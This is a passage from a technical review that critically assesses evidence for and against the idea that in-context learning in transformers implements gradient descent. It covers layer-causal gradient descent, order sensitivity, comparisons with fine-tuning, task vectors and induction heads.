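In the three-layer network, LCGD would compare the output of layer 1, which is 1, directly with the target, which is 2. It would therefore raise $w_1$ whether the third weight is 1 or $-1$. If the third weight is $-1$, raising $w_1$ alone moves the final output further from the target. LCGD therefore makes sense only if the layers represent information in the same way, so that a vector that favours "Positive" in a low layer still favours it at the top. Residual connections make this plausible in a transformer, but they don't guarantee it.

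### Steps that a forward pass could not easily perform

Deutch and colleagues put layer causality first, then simplicity and closeness to ordinary fine-tuning, and accepted that some of the method's steps would be implausible in a forward pass. For example, LCGD differentiates through the whole attention layer, including the softmax, and they acknowledge that a single attention layer could not plausibly compute that derivative.

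The loss creates another difficulty. Its error signal is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual next token, mapped back through $U$. To compute this signal during a forward pass, every attention layer would need access to the output embeddings of the entire vocabulary.

LCGD's token-by-token updates are also hard to reconcile with attention. A layer's output at one token determines its error, which changes how the same layer processes the next token. In a forward pass, an attention layer uses keys and values computed from its inputs, never from its own outputs at earlier tokens. LCGD removes the dependence on higher layers but makes each layer depend on its own earlier outputs. The regression construction avoids this self-dependence by using a new layer for every gradient step.

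### A reversal between two measures

Deutch and colleagues applied LCGD and ordinary fine-tuning to the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT model and compared each with in-context learning. These are the averages over the six classification datasets:

| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | LCGD |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised SimAOU | 0.187 | 0.279 |
| SimAOU | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| SimAM | 0.435 | 0.283 |
| SimAM-delta | 0.267 | 0.336 |

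LCGD is closer to in-context learning than ordinary fine-tuning is on three of the measures, but not on SimAM. Ordinary fine-tuning has the higher SimAM on all six datasets, while LCGD has the higher SimAM-delta on five. On CB, for example, LCGD scores 0.04 on SimAM and 0.38 on SimAM-delta, compared with 0.20 and 0.25 for ordinary fine-tuning. Someone using only SimAM, the original measure, would conclude that respecting the order of the layers makes gradient descent less similar to in-context learning.

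LCGD scores lower on SimAM than the model does with no training. Its score is 0.283, while Dai and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.338 between this model's in-context and zero-shot attention weights, although the two experiments used different demonstrations. Large updates could explain the lower score, since they can reduce SimAM even if they point in the right direction. SimAM-delta avoids that problem, but a constant added to all raw weights could still account for part of LCGD's lead.

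LCGD leads on the corrected measures on every dataset except AGNews, where ordinary fine-tuning scores higher with both SimAOU (0.18 against 0.13) and SimAM-delta (0.50 against 0.43). Deutch and colleagues wrongly state in the caption of their results table that LCGD has the higher SimAOU on every dataset, which is true only of the normalised version. AGNews was also the dataset on which fine-tuning raised accuracy most in the original experiments with this model, by 19 percentage points. Deutch and colleagues report no accuracies for LCGD, so one can't tell whether it improves the model's answers.

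### Differences between layers

If layer causality explained the improvement, LCGD's advantage should be largest in the lower layers, where ordinary gradients bring in the most information from above, and shrink towards the top. The measurements fit this only in part. With SimAM-delta, LCGD leads in the first half of the model except at layer 9, but ordinary fine-tuning is well ahead in layers 12 to 17. From layer 18 onwards, the two scores decline roughly together. With SimAOU, LCGD has a small lead in every layer except 1, 3 and the last. Layers 1 and 3 are among the lowest, where the lead should have been easiest to see.

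Deutch and colleagues expected LCGD to approximate ordinary gradient descent. They compared the changes the two methods make, using one seed per dataset, and found an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.2 on most datasets. They concluded that a direction shared by both methods could not explain most of either method's similarity to in-context learning.

A rough calculation with the SimAOU averages supports them. If the two methods shared only the direction of the in-context change, their similarity would be about $0.102 \cdot 0.167 \approx 0.017$. The measured similarity is much higher, so most of what they share is unrelated to in-context learning. Even the best weighted combination of the two updates would account for only 3 to 4 per cent of the squared length of the in-context change. Both estimates treat averages as if they were single cosines.

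### Other explanations for the improvement

Deutch and colleagues showed that LCGD produces larger gradients than ordinary fine-tuning on the Subj dataset. They suspected that stronger changes might accumulate across layers and training steps and raise the similarity for reasons unrelated to layer causality. Cosine similarity does not depend on the length of a change, but a large update in a low layer also alters the input to every layer above it. One could test this explanation by rescaling the LCGD updates in each layer to the size of the ordinary fine-tuning updates.

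They also reused the learning rates and other settings from the original study, which Dai and colleagues had chosen to maximise the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. Tuning these settings for LCGD could raise its scores, but it could also show that its current lead comes from an accidental difference in step size. The number of steps may matter too, because LCGD updates the weights after every token, while Dai and colleagues updated them once per demonstration. A review of fifty tokens would lead to about fifty updates instead of one. A fairer comparison would also update the weights after every token in ordinary fine-tuning.

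LCGD in the trained model scores clearly higher than the untrained models only on SimAM-delta. On the five datasets with untrained scores, it averages 0.32 on this measure, compared with 0.15 for ordinary fine-tuning in the fully random model, and it scores higher on all five. On SimAOU, the random model that kept its trained embeddings still scores higher than LCGD on MR (0.24 against 0.21) and Subj (0.20 against 0.18).

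Even the clear lead on SimAM-delta lacks a proper control. Deutch and colleagues ran only ordinary fine-tuning on the untrained models, so their comparison changes both the model and the training method. LCGD pushes every layer's output towards the words of the demonstrations, which might raise the similarity in an untrained model too. Applying LCGD to the untrained models would show whether it does. Deutch and colleagues call their results mixed and draw no definite conclusion for or against layer-causal optimisers. The average SimAOU for LCGD is 0.167, which means that its change is still about 80 degrees away from the in-context change.

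### Functional gradient descent

Deutch and colleagues saw a possible justification for LCGD in functional gradient descent, which changes the predictions of a function directly instead of changing a list of parameters. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, proved that a transformer can perform one such step per layer. The prediction starts at $f_0 = 0$ and develops according to

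$$f_{\ell+1}(x) = f_\ell(x) + r_\ell\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f_\ell(x_i)\big)\,K(x, x_i).$$

Here $K$ is the kernel and $r_\ell$ the step size. Each example's remaining error changes the prediction most at inputs similar to its own. If $K$ is the dot product, this is von Oswald and colleagues' construction of gradient descent on a linear model.

Other kernels allow non-linear functions. For example, the demonstrations $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ fit the function $|x|$. With the dot product as the kernel, the two examples cancel out, and the prediction for $x = 2$ stays at 0 in every layer. Attention with the ReLU function instead sets negative dot products to zero, which gives a valid kernel for one-dimensional inputs, though not in general. Each layer then uses only the errors left by the layer below, and with a step size of 0.5, the predictions for $x = 2$ after one, two and three layers are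 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2.

Softmax attention nearly matches this scheme with an exponential kernel, except that it divides by the sum of the similarities, so the step size varies with the query. Cheng and colleagues trained small transformers on synthetic functions drawn from distributions defined by a chosen kernel. Among the attention functions other than softmax, the one that matched the kernel had the lowest error. But on data from the exponential kernel, three-layer softmax models did better than models with the exact kernel when the prompt had at least six examples. They conjectured that softmax implements an algorithm that needs fewer layers but more data.

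They also proved that if the attention layers may change only the labels, the weights for functional gradient descent are a stationary point of the training loss, where its gradient is zero. Without that constraint, the stationary point they found combines functional gradient steps with transformations of the inputs, much as GD++ does. In their experiments, training consistently led to weights of the predicted form.

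Like LCGD, functional gradient descent uses no gradients from higher layers, but it builds up one prediction over successive layers without changing the transformer's weights. LCGD changes those weights and makes every layer predict the next token separately. Functional gradient descent is therefore a form of the shallow correspondence, and evidence for it would not support the strong one. Deutch and colleagues suggest using the corrected similarity measures to compare such shallow methods with in-context learning in language models.

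### Later proposals that work layer by layer

Later theoretical work has moved functional gradient descent closer to tasks like labelling film reviews, where the answer is a category instead of a number. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent. *In-Context Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) notes that most such studies assume every example has a label, and considers prompts where many have none.

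Prompts can also be rewritten as weight changes layer by layer. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), Innocenti and Achour extended the result of Dherin and colleagues to other token positions and higher blocks, and studied the updates in a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression. These updates respect layer causality because they need nothing from higher layers, but this follows automatically from rewriting a forward pass.

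Dherin and colleagues also found that in a model with attention, the implicit weight changes from additional examples shrank towards zero as the prompt grew, whereas in a comparable recurrent network the changes remained unstable. They took this to explain why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. However, softmax attention would tend to produce such shrinkage anyway, as in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment.

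## Differences in sensitivity to example order and in predictions

Similarity scores compare the effects of demonstrations and fine-tuning inside a model, while Shen and colleagues compared the outputs. If in-context learning is gradient descent on the demonstrations, reordering them should affect in-context learning and fine-tuning equally, and both should assign similar probabilities to the next word. Shen and colleagues found neither result in LLaMA-7B. However, they fine-tuned for 200 passes over the demonstrations, whereas Dai and colleagues had used one.

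### The order argument

Take two orders, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, of the same demonstrations. If fine-tuning is equivalent to in-context learning, the fine-tuned model must match the prompted model for both orders. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the theorem that Shen and colleagues use:

$$M_{\Theta_0}(\sigma_A, x) - M_{\Theta_0}(\sigma_B, x) = M_{\Theta_{\sigma_A}}(x) - M_{\Theta_{\sigma_B}}(x).$$

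The left side is the effect of reordering the prompt, and the right side is the effect of reordering the training data. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradients of all demonstrations before each step. An average doesn't depend on order, so the right side is zero. The left side is generally nonzero because a token in a GPT-style model can attend only to earlier tokens, so a demonstration's vectors depend on what comes before it.

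Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Order Matters* that newer models remain sensitive to order. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5-nano and open models with up to 27 billion parameters, using ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. Reordering a set changed accuracy by an average standard deviation of 0.0197, or about two percentage points. Replacing the set while keeping the order fixed had only a slightly larger effect, 0.0225. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to order. From the smallest to the largest model, the standard deviation from reordering fell from 0.0223 to 0.0119 for Qwen2.5 but rose from 0.0184 to 0.0277 for Llama 3.

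Any effect of example order rules out an exact equivalence with full-batch gradient descent, but an approximate one could survive if order effects are small compared with the demonstrations' other effects. *Batch-ICL* (2024) offers some support for treating them as small. Its method runs the model once per demonstration, averages the resulting hidden states at one layer, and inserts the average into a zero-shot run. Order can't affect the result, yet the method reportedly performs better than an ordinary prompt. Order sensitivity may therefore be a side effect of how models read prompts and not necessary for in-context learning. But the claim under test concerns the ordinary forward pass, which is sensitive to order.

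Shen and colleagues apply the same argument to gradient descent on an implicit sub-model (the shallow correspondence). The argument is weaker there because, with a causal mask, even stacked layers with von Oswald and colleagues' hand-written weights will generally give different answers when the examples are reordered.

### Training on one example at a time

Deutch and colleagues replied that the mismatch in order sensitivity applies only to full-batch gradient descent. Dai and colleagues updated the weights after each demonstration, and this kind of training does depend on order.

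A regression with two weights shows how the order of gradient descent updates can change a prediction. The demonstrations are the input $(1, 0)$ with label 1 and the input $(1, 1)$ with label 3, which the weights $(1, 2)$ fit exactly. The weights start at zero, the learning rate is 0.5, and the loss is half the squared error. One update on each demonstration, in this order, gives the weights $(1.75, 1.25)$. The reverse order gives $(1.25, 1.5)$. For the query $(0, 1)$, the prediction is 1.25 with the first order and 1.5 with the reverse.

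Shen and colleagues had anticipated the reply and measured sequential methods too. They put eight AGNews demonstrations in ten orders, calculated how much the probability of each token in LLaMA-7B's vocabulary varied between orders, and added up this variation to get a sensitivity score. In-context learning scored much higher than stochastic gradient descent or Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each weight. They found the same pattern with different batch sizes and in two other models, Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

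This comparison is less informative than it looks because the training was so long. Shen and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, or complete passes through the demonstrations, and took a measurement every 20. In the regression example, the gap between the two predictions shrinks by a quarter with each pass. After 20 passes it is about 0.001, down from 0.25, because both orders lead to the same solution. A large language model can also fit eight labels almost perfectly in any order. As one would expect, Shen and colleagues found that gradient descent became less sensitive to order as training went on. Dai and colleagues' procedure stops after one pass, before the effect of order has had time to fade.

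Small steps cause a problem for the other side, however. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients for two demonstrations at the starting weights, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how those gradients change as the weights move. To leading order, one pass changes the weights by $-\eta(g_1 + g_2)$, and the two orders differ by

$$\eta^2\,(H_2g_1 - H_1g_2).$$

The change in the predictions is proportional to the learning rate $\eta$, but the effect of order is proportional to $\eta^2$. With a learning rate of 0.05 in the regression example, the predictions after one pass are 0.1475 and 0.15. They move about a tenth as far as before, but the gap between them is a hundredth as large. Sequential updates can therefore explain the order effects of in-context learning only if the implicit steps are fairly large.

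The order argument rules out an exact match with full-batch gradient descent on the model's own weights. The only evidence so far against a match with sequential training comes from the wrong stage of that training, since neither group measured order sensitivity after a single pass with updates large enough to matter. Using AGNews may also have exaggerated the contrast, because order mattered more on it than on any of the other six datasets for which Li and colleagues give separate results.

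### Comparing the predicted tokens

To compare predictions, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight demonstrations from AGNews, SST-2, CB or RTE. RTE, like CB, involves judging whether one statement follows from another. They then fine-tuned the model on the same demonstrations for 200 epochs, at four learning rates. They computed the loss only on the labels, whereas Dai and colleagues had also trained on the text of the reviews.

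Some runs fine-tuned the whole model, while others fine-tuned only the value matrix $W_V$ of a single layer, which stood in for the implicit sub-model. This layer was picked at random, either from layers 16 to 20 or from the last four of the model's 32 layers.

They used three measures. Accuracy is the share of queries for which the correct label is the most probable token in the entire vocabulary. This is stricter than Dai and colleagues' method, which compared only the label words with one another. Token overlap takes the ten most probable tokens under each procedure and counts what share of them appear in both lists. Overlap cosine similarity (OCS) also uses the probabilities. If $O$ is the set of shared tokens, $p^1$ and $p^2$ are the probabilities under the two procedures, and $K = 10$, then

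$$\text{OCS} = \frac{\sum_{t\in O} p^1(t)\,p^2(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t\in O}p^1(t)^2\;\sum_{t\in O}p^2(t)^2\;(K - |O|)}}.$$

The factor $K - |O|$ is meant to penalise tokens that appear in only one list. It would be zero if all ten matched, so in that case Shen and colleagues replace it with 1. The rest of the formula is an ordinary cosine, which can't exceed 1, so the number of shared tokens sets a ceiling on the score:

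| Shared tokens | Token overlap | Highest possible OCS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

The maximum score is the same for nine shared tokens as for ten, but it falls by 29 per cent when the number drops from nine to eight. With one shared token, the score is always 0.33, even if one procedure gives that token a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.001. With no shared tokens, the formula is undefined. The penalty also ignores how probable the missing tokens are. An ordinary cosine over both full lists, with zeros for missing tokens, would avoid these problems. Token overlap also ignores probability, so a near-certain answer counts the same as the tenth most probable token, which the model might almost never choose.

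To interpret the agreement between in-context learning and fine-tuning, Shen and colleagues compared it with the agreement between two prompts that contain the same demonstrations in different orders. This is a sensible ceiling, because we can't expect fine-tuning to match in-context learning better than in-context learning matches itself. Fine-tuning fell well short of this ceiling on both measures. The gap appeared on all four datasets, for the whole model and for single value matrices. On AGNews with eight demonstrations, the gap was similar in four models ranging from GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, to LLaMA-7B. Reordering the prompt thus changes the predictions less than replacing the prompt with fine-tuning does, even though reordering has a large effect on in-context learning compared with its effect on stochastic gradient descent.

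Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with one another, varying the learning rate or the number of epochs. Most pairs had low token overlap and low OCS, except early in training. They took this as a sign that gradient descent changes a model drastically. But the result also weakens the main comparison, because all of these models were trained by gradient descent on the same kind of data and still disagreed. Low agreement between in-context learning and fine-tuning therefore can't show that in-context learning isn't gradient descent. A stronger test would be to look for one combination of learning rate and training time that brings fine-tuning close to the in-context predictions on every dataset.

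With a single demonstration, at least one version of fine-tuning nearly matched the accuracy of in-context learning on each dataset. Shen and colleagues gave this little weight because the best-matching version varied by dataset and the two methods' predicted distributions still differed. In-context learning also typically gained more from a second demonstration than fine-tuning did.

### Too many steps on too few examples

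With eight demonstrations, fine-tuning performed poorly. Its accuracy rose considerably when Shen and colleagues used 512:

| Dataset | 8 demonstrations | 512 demonstrations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| AGNews | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| RTE | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| CB | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

SST-2 and RTE each have two labels, so guessing between them would score about 0.5. Fine-tuning on eight RTE examples scored lower, which is possible because the model can also predict a token that isn't a label. Deutch and colleagues list only 250 training examples for CB, so the 512 demonstrations used for that dataset must include repeats or examples from outside the training set.

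Shen and colleagues attribute the low scores to overfitting, where the model fits its few training examples without learning the general task. In-context learning needs far fewer examples, which they take as further evidence that it works differently, perhaps by recognising a task the model already knows. Their reading is reasonable, but fine-tuning for 200 epochs on eight examples makes overfitting likely. If each layer of LLaMA-7B performed one implicit gradient step, a forward pass would contain at most 32 steps, and Dai and colleagues' version has only one per demonstration. The comparison with fine-tuning to convergence therefore doesn't show that in-context learning differs from a few steps of gradient descent.

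The tests of the implicit sub-model have a more basic problem. Shen and colleagues could not try every subset of the weights, so they had to guess where such a model might be. They chose $W_V$ because von Oswald and colleagues' construction stores the initial weights $W_0$ of its small regression model there. But in that construction, the demonstrations change the label entries in the residual stream, not $W_V$, and the loss is a squared regression error. Fine-tuning $W_V$ to predict the next token changes something different and uses a different loss, so its failure to match in-context learning is weak evidence against the shallow correspondence.

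These objections matter less for Hypothesis 1, which is universal, because one clear mismatch refutes it and Shen and colleagues found many. The case against narrower claims depends on whether the mismatches persist under other kinds of fine-tuning and on other tasks.

### Learning new facts from text

Recent studies have compared how the two procedures generalise when both receive the same information. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a collection of invented facts or put the collection into the prompt. For the largest datasets, the prompt included only one eighth of the documents. They then asked questions whose answers followed from the facts but were not stated word for word.

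One dataset, from earlier work on the "reversal curse", has 3,600 training examples about fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always comes before the description, as in a sentence introducing Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". In the test, the model had to match a description to one of four names. With the dataset in its prompt, it answered almost every question correctly. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because it chose names that had followed a description during training.

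The likely reason is that training on the sentence makes the description more probable after the name, but nothing in the loss directly makes the name more probable after the description. If the sentence is in the prompt, the question's tokens can attend to the description and retrieve the name associated with it.

In-context learning had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on other datasets. Lampinen and colleagues wrote a hundred comparisons with nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and tested whether the model could reverse them. They also used 69 syllogisms, and 2,200 short documents about a hierarchy of 110 categories modelled on real animals and objects. In-context learning did better overall on each dataset, but it barely helped with categories that had only one fact in the documents. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals within the hierarchy, perhaps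 because related facts supported the answer. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, in-context learning did worse than fine-tuning on some questions, including syllogisms.

*New News* (2025) also reports a gap between fine-tuning on news and reading the same news in context, across models of several sizes. Placing a context prefix before the training text almost completely prevented the models from learning that text, an effect the paper calls "contextual shadowing". Lampinen and colleagues observed something similar and suggest that when the context already makes a piece of text likely, the loss on that text is low, so the gradient changes the model little.

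The celebrity result is strong evidence against the strong correspondence for this kind of material. If the forward pass imitated fine-tuning on the sentences in the prompt, it should fail on the reversed questions too. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation. The pretrained model starts near chance and never learns the reversal during fine-tuning, so stopping earlier probably wouldn't bring it near the in-context result. The shallow correspondence is harder to test this way, because a small implicit model could store the link between name and description in both directions. Gradient descent on that model would then generalise differently from gradient descent on Gemini's weights.

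A defender of the strong correspondence could also say that the implicit training data differ from the literal text. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the documents, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then did about as well as in-context learning on the celebrities, and often better on the hierarchy. Gradient descent can therefore reach the right answers if it trains on the right sentences. But the defender would still have to specify which sentences the forward pass implicitly trains on, because otherwise the claim would fit any pattern of generalisation.

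These experiments also use the term "in-context learning" broadly. The prompts contained documents, with an instruction to use them, instead of input-label pairs, so the task resembles reading comprehension more than learning to classify film reviews. In one smaller experiment, however, the examples were input-output pairs, and the model had to transform mathematical expressions by applying invented rules in new combinations. In-context learning generally did better than fine-tuning with few examples, but its performance stayed roughly stable as the number of examples grew, while fine-tuning improved steadily.

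### Artificial languages and confidence

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) found an advantage in the opposite direction. They generated strings from artificial grammars, so that the models could not have learned the answers in pretraining, and gave the same strings to 18 models either as training data or as a prompt. They then tested whether each model assigned a lower loss to valid new strings than to strings with one error. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

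Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. With prompts of up to 32 strings, the average in-context score ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning also scored higher in most models when both methods used the same number of strings, although in-context learning came close in three of them. When Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five rules of the grammar and tested the models on the new language, the two methods did about equally well, and both coped only with the smallest change.

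In-context learning was also more sensitive to the symbols in the strings, and it did worst with tokens that hardly occur in pretraining data. Fine-tuning the whole model can change how it represents such tokens, while in-context learning uses the existing representations, and no choice of learning rate would remove that difference.

Ghosh and colleagues then correlated the losses that fine-tuning and in-context learning gave to the same test strings. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. They concluded that the two procedures resemble each other while both have only partly learnt the language, and diverge later. A simpler explanation might be that fine-tuning approaches a perfect score with more strings while in-context learning often doesn't, so the gap in performance widens. Matching the procedures by test score instead of by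 number of strings would separate these explanations. Even a high correlation would need to be compared with a baseline, since any two models may have high losses on the same strings.

In-context learning and fine-tuning also differ in how confident they make a model. Mishra and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 90 per cent confident but right only 60 per cent of the time has an error of 0.3. The researchers tested a Qwen model with four billion parameters, using four examples, on eleven combinations of training and test dataset. In-context learning had a lower error than fine-tuning in ten combinations and tied in the other. On yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, its error was 0.07, compared with 0.29 for fine-tuning.

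Neither method was consistently more accurate. On the same reasoning questions, in-context learning scored 66.0 per cent and fine-tuning 52.4 per cent. But when the examples were film reviews and the test sentences came from financial news, in-context learning scored only 41.9 per cent and fine-tuning 68.4 per cent. Training to convergence on four examples would be expected to cause the overconfidence seen after fine-tuning, so that result also doesn't show how a single small step would compare.

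Whether fine-tuning or in-context learning performs better therefore depends on the task, and the difference need not come from the learning algorithm. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) derives limits on each from the amount of information it can store and use, assuming that the examples are independent draws from one task. If all the examples fit into the context and the model retains them completely, fine-tuning can do better only to the extent that the model fails to use what it has in context. If the fine-tuned weights can't store enough information, no amount of training data will let fine-tuning match in-context learning. On this analysis, fine-tuning's better performance on the artificial languages could mean that models leave much of the information in their prompts unused. A model that ran gradient descent poorly on its prompt could also perform worse than fine-tuning.

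## Interventions inside pretrained language models

In an intervention, the experimenter changes one internal state of a model, lets the rest of the computation run as usual, and checks whether the model still learns from its demonstrations. The experimenter may remove the state (ablation), overwrite it with a state copied from another run (patching), or add a vector to it. If the answers change, the state affects them. Similarity scores can't show this because they are computed without changing the model, and they can be positive even in a model with random weights.

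However, an intervention's effect on a model's answers doesn't identify the algorithm that produced them. To test for gradient descent, an intervention has to change something for which gradient descent and rival explanations predict different results.

### Extracting a task from its demonstrations

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, searched for internal states that convey which task the demonstrations show. One task was to give the opposite of a word, with demonstrations such as "hot" and "cold". In GPT-J, which has 448 attention heads, the procedure was:

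1. Run the model on many antonym prompts that it answers correctly. Record what each head adds to the residual stream at the last token, and average this over the prompts. Since the queries differ, the average mostly keeps what the prompts have in common.
2. Shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, so that "hot" might come before "slow". The correct antonym of the query becomes less probable.
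3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.10 to 0.25, for example, the head's causal effect is 0.15.
4. Repeat this for every head, average the effects over many tasks and prompts, and select the ten heads with the largest effects.
5. Add up these heads' average outputs for antonyms. The sum is the function vector.
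6. Give the model a new word without demonstrations, add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token in layer 9, and see whether the model produces the antonym.

Todd and colleagues applied the method to more than 40 tasks. These are average accuracies, in per cent, on six of them, including antonyms, capital cities and French translation:

| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers with vector |
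|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The tests used only queries that the model answered correctly with ten intact demonstrations, so the accuracies measure how much of its in-context performance the vector restored. Averaging the whole hidden state instead of selecting heads raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy only to 9.5 per cent. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x" means', GPT-J produced the antonym of x 55.2 per cent of the time with the vector and 1.5 per cent without it.

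Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, patched the whole state of one token. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model should answer "Yellow". They replaced "Corn" with a dummy query, "Plum", and recorded the state of the last arrow at an intermediate layer. This state is the task vector. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the arrow's state at the same layer with the task vector, so the later layers received the query and the vector but no demonstrations. Over 18 tasks and seven models with up to 30 billion parameters, the procedure kept about 80 to 90 per cent of normal in-context accuracy. Without demonstrations or a vector, the models reached only 10 to 20 per cent.

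Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrated another. When the prompt demonstrated choosing the last item of a list and the vector came from prompts that demonstrated choosing the first, the model gave the first item 78 per cent of the time. The later layers therefore relied mainly on the vector, even when they could attend to the demonstrations.

These results fit one part of the gradient descent account. Fine-tuning also has two stages, first computing a weight update from the demonstrations without using the query, and then applying the updated weights to any query. But every method that estimates parameters from examples has two such stages, and so does recognising a familiar task and then performing it. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain how the model forms or uses the vector.

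### A label or a weight update?

A task vector could be a compressed weight update that contains what the model has learnt from the demonstrations. It could also be a label for an ability the model already has, with the same effect as an instruction such as "give the opposite".

Some observations suggest that the vector acts as a label for a task the model already knows. When Hendel and colleagues converted task vectors into scores for words in the vocabulary, the vector for translating French into English favoured "English", a word that did not appear in the prompt. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lost most of their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that the vectors trigger further computation instead of containing the answer. A few antonym pairs also can't teach the model the opposite of a word that isn't among them, so that knowledge must come from pretraining.

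But fine-tuning on a few antonym pairs would also work mainly by bringing out knowledge the model already has. A better test would use nonsense words paired with arbitrary labels. If a vector taken from such a prompt let the model label those words without the demonstrations, the vector would have to contain information learnt from the demonstrations. Familiar tasks such as translation and naming capitals can't provide this evidence. Even a positive result would not show that the model uses gradient descent, because any method that stores the pairs would produce the same result.

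Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, derived a more specific prediction. They analysed linear transformers trained on regression prompts with an arrow token between each input and its label. In their solution, the first layer writes a weighted combination of the demonstrations into the arrow token. Call its input part $x_{\text{tv}}$ and its label part $y_{\text{tv}}$. If an experimenter inserts this vector into a zero-shot prompt, the next layer treats it as a single demonstration. One gradient step from zero then gives the prediction

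$$\hat y = \eta\,(x_{\text{tv}}\cdot x)\,y_{\text{tv}}.$$

Every prediction $\hat y$ is a multiple of the same vector. If the model outputs the word whose vector has the largest dot product with $\hat y$, it can output only two words, one for positive multiples and one for negative. Dong and colleagues devised tasks that no predictor of this kind can solve, and report that task vectors also fail on them in real language models. Inserting several vectors into prompts with demonstrations improved performance.

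This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the theory predicted a failure that might not have occurred. But taken literally, the formula also predicts failure on antonyms, where one vector leads to many different correct answers. The model succeeds on antonyms, so its later layers must supply the word pairs, and the formula can't describe the whole computation. The failures also fit the other reading, since a pretrained model may have no label for an unusual mapping.

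*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed vectors also have trouble with harder tasks. Its alternative uses the exact split of softmax attention described earlier, in which the demonstrations scale down what a head takes from the other tokens by a factor $w$ and add their own contribution $b$. Xiong and colleagues recorded $w$ and $b$ throughout the model, averaged them over several queries, and applied them in zero-shot runs. If $w = 0.6$ and $b = 2$, for instance, a head output of 10 becomes 8 and an output of 0 becomes 2, whereas a fixed vector would shift both outputs by the same amount.

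This method performed best overall among those compared and recovered much of the benefit of demonstrations. The tests covered four models with three to eight billion parameters and eight tasks ranging from translation to mathematics. The operation is equivalent to changing the matrix that combines the heads and adding a constant. A largely fixed set of adjustments can therefore produce much of the demonstrations' effect, as we would expect if in-context learning worked like fine-tuning. But Xiong and colleagues obtained the adjustments by running the model with the demonstrations, and they did not use a loss or gradient to calculate them.

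They could also average the adjustments from separate batches of demonstrations, and so use more examples than a single prompt contained. Gradients can be combined this way, but so can evidence about which task the examples belong to.

### Induction heads as gradient steps

An older explanation of in-context learning relies on copying. If the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head makes the token that followed it more probable. For example, if "Mr Dursley" has appeared, the head makes "Dursley" more probable after the next "Mr". The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the position of the next one.

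*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* presents ablations as its strongest evidence. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, measured by how much better the model predicts late tokens than early ones. The researchers also changed the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous token. This change let one-layer models form induction heads, which they normally can't, and their in-context learning improved markedly. For models with feed-forward layers, the paper calls the ablation evidence only suggestive, and it includes no ablations of the largest models.

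Some induction heads do more than copy repeated text. In one test on a model with 13 billion parameters, each line of the prompt paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for the pair's category. One head directed about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the correct category, even though the words differed. A head like this could help classify film reviews by finding similar reviews in the prompt and copying their labels.

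Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that induction heads are a special case of gradient descent. Treat each token as an input $x_i$ and the token after it as its label $y_i$. A first layer puts the two together, and a second takes a gradient step. Suppose that different tokens have vectors of length one at right angles to each other, and that token A has been followed twice by B and once by C. Leaving out the factor that averages over examples, a step from zero predicts

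$$\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot A) = 2\eta B + \eta C.$$

An induction head with linear attention computes the same sum. With softmax attention concentrated on the three matches, it would output the average, two thirds B and one third C. Removing the head therefore can't show whether it copies or performs gradient descent, because here both descriptions refer to the same calculation.

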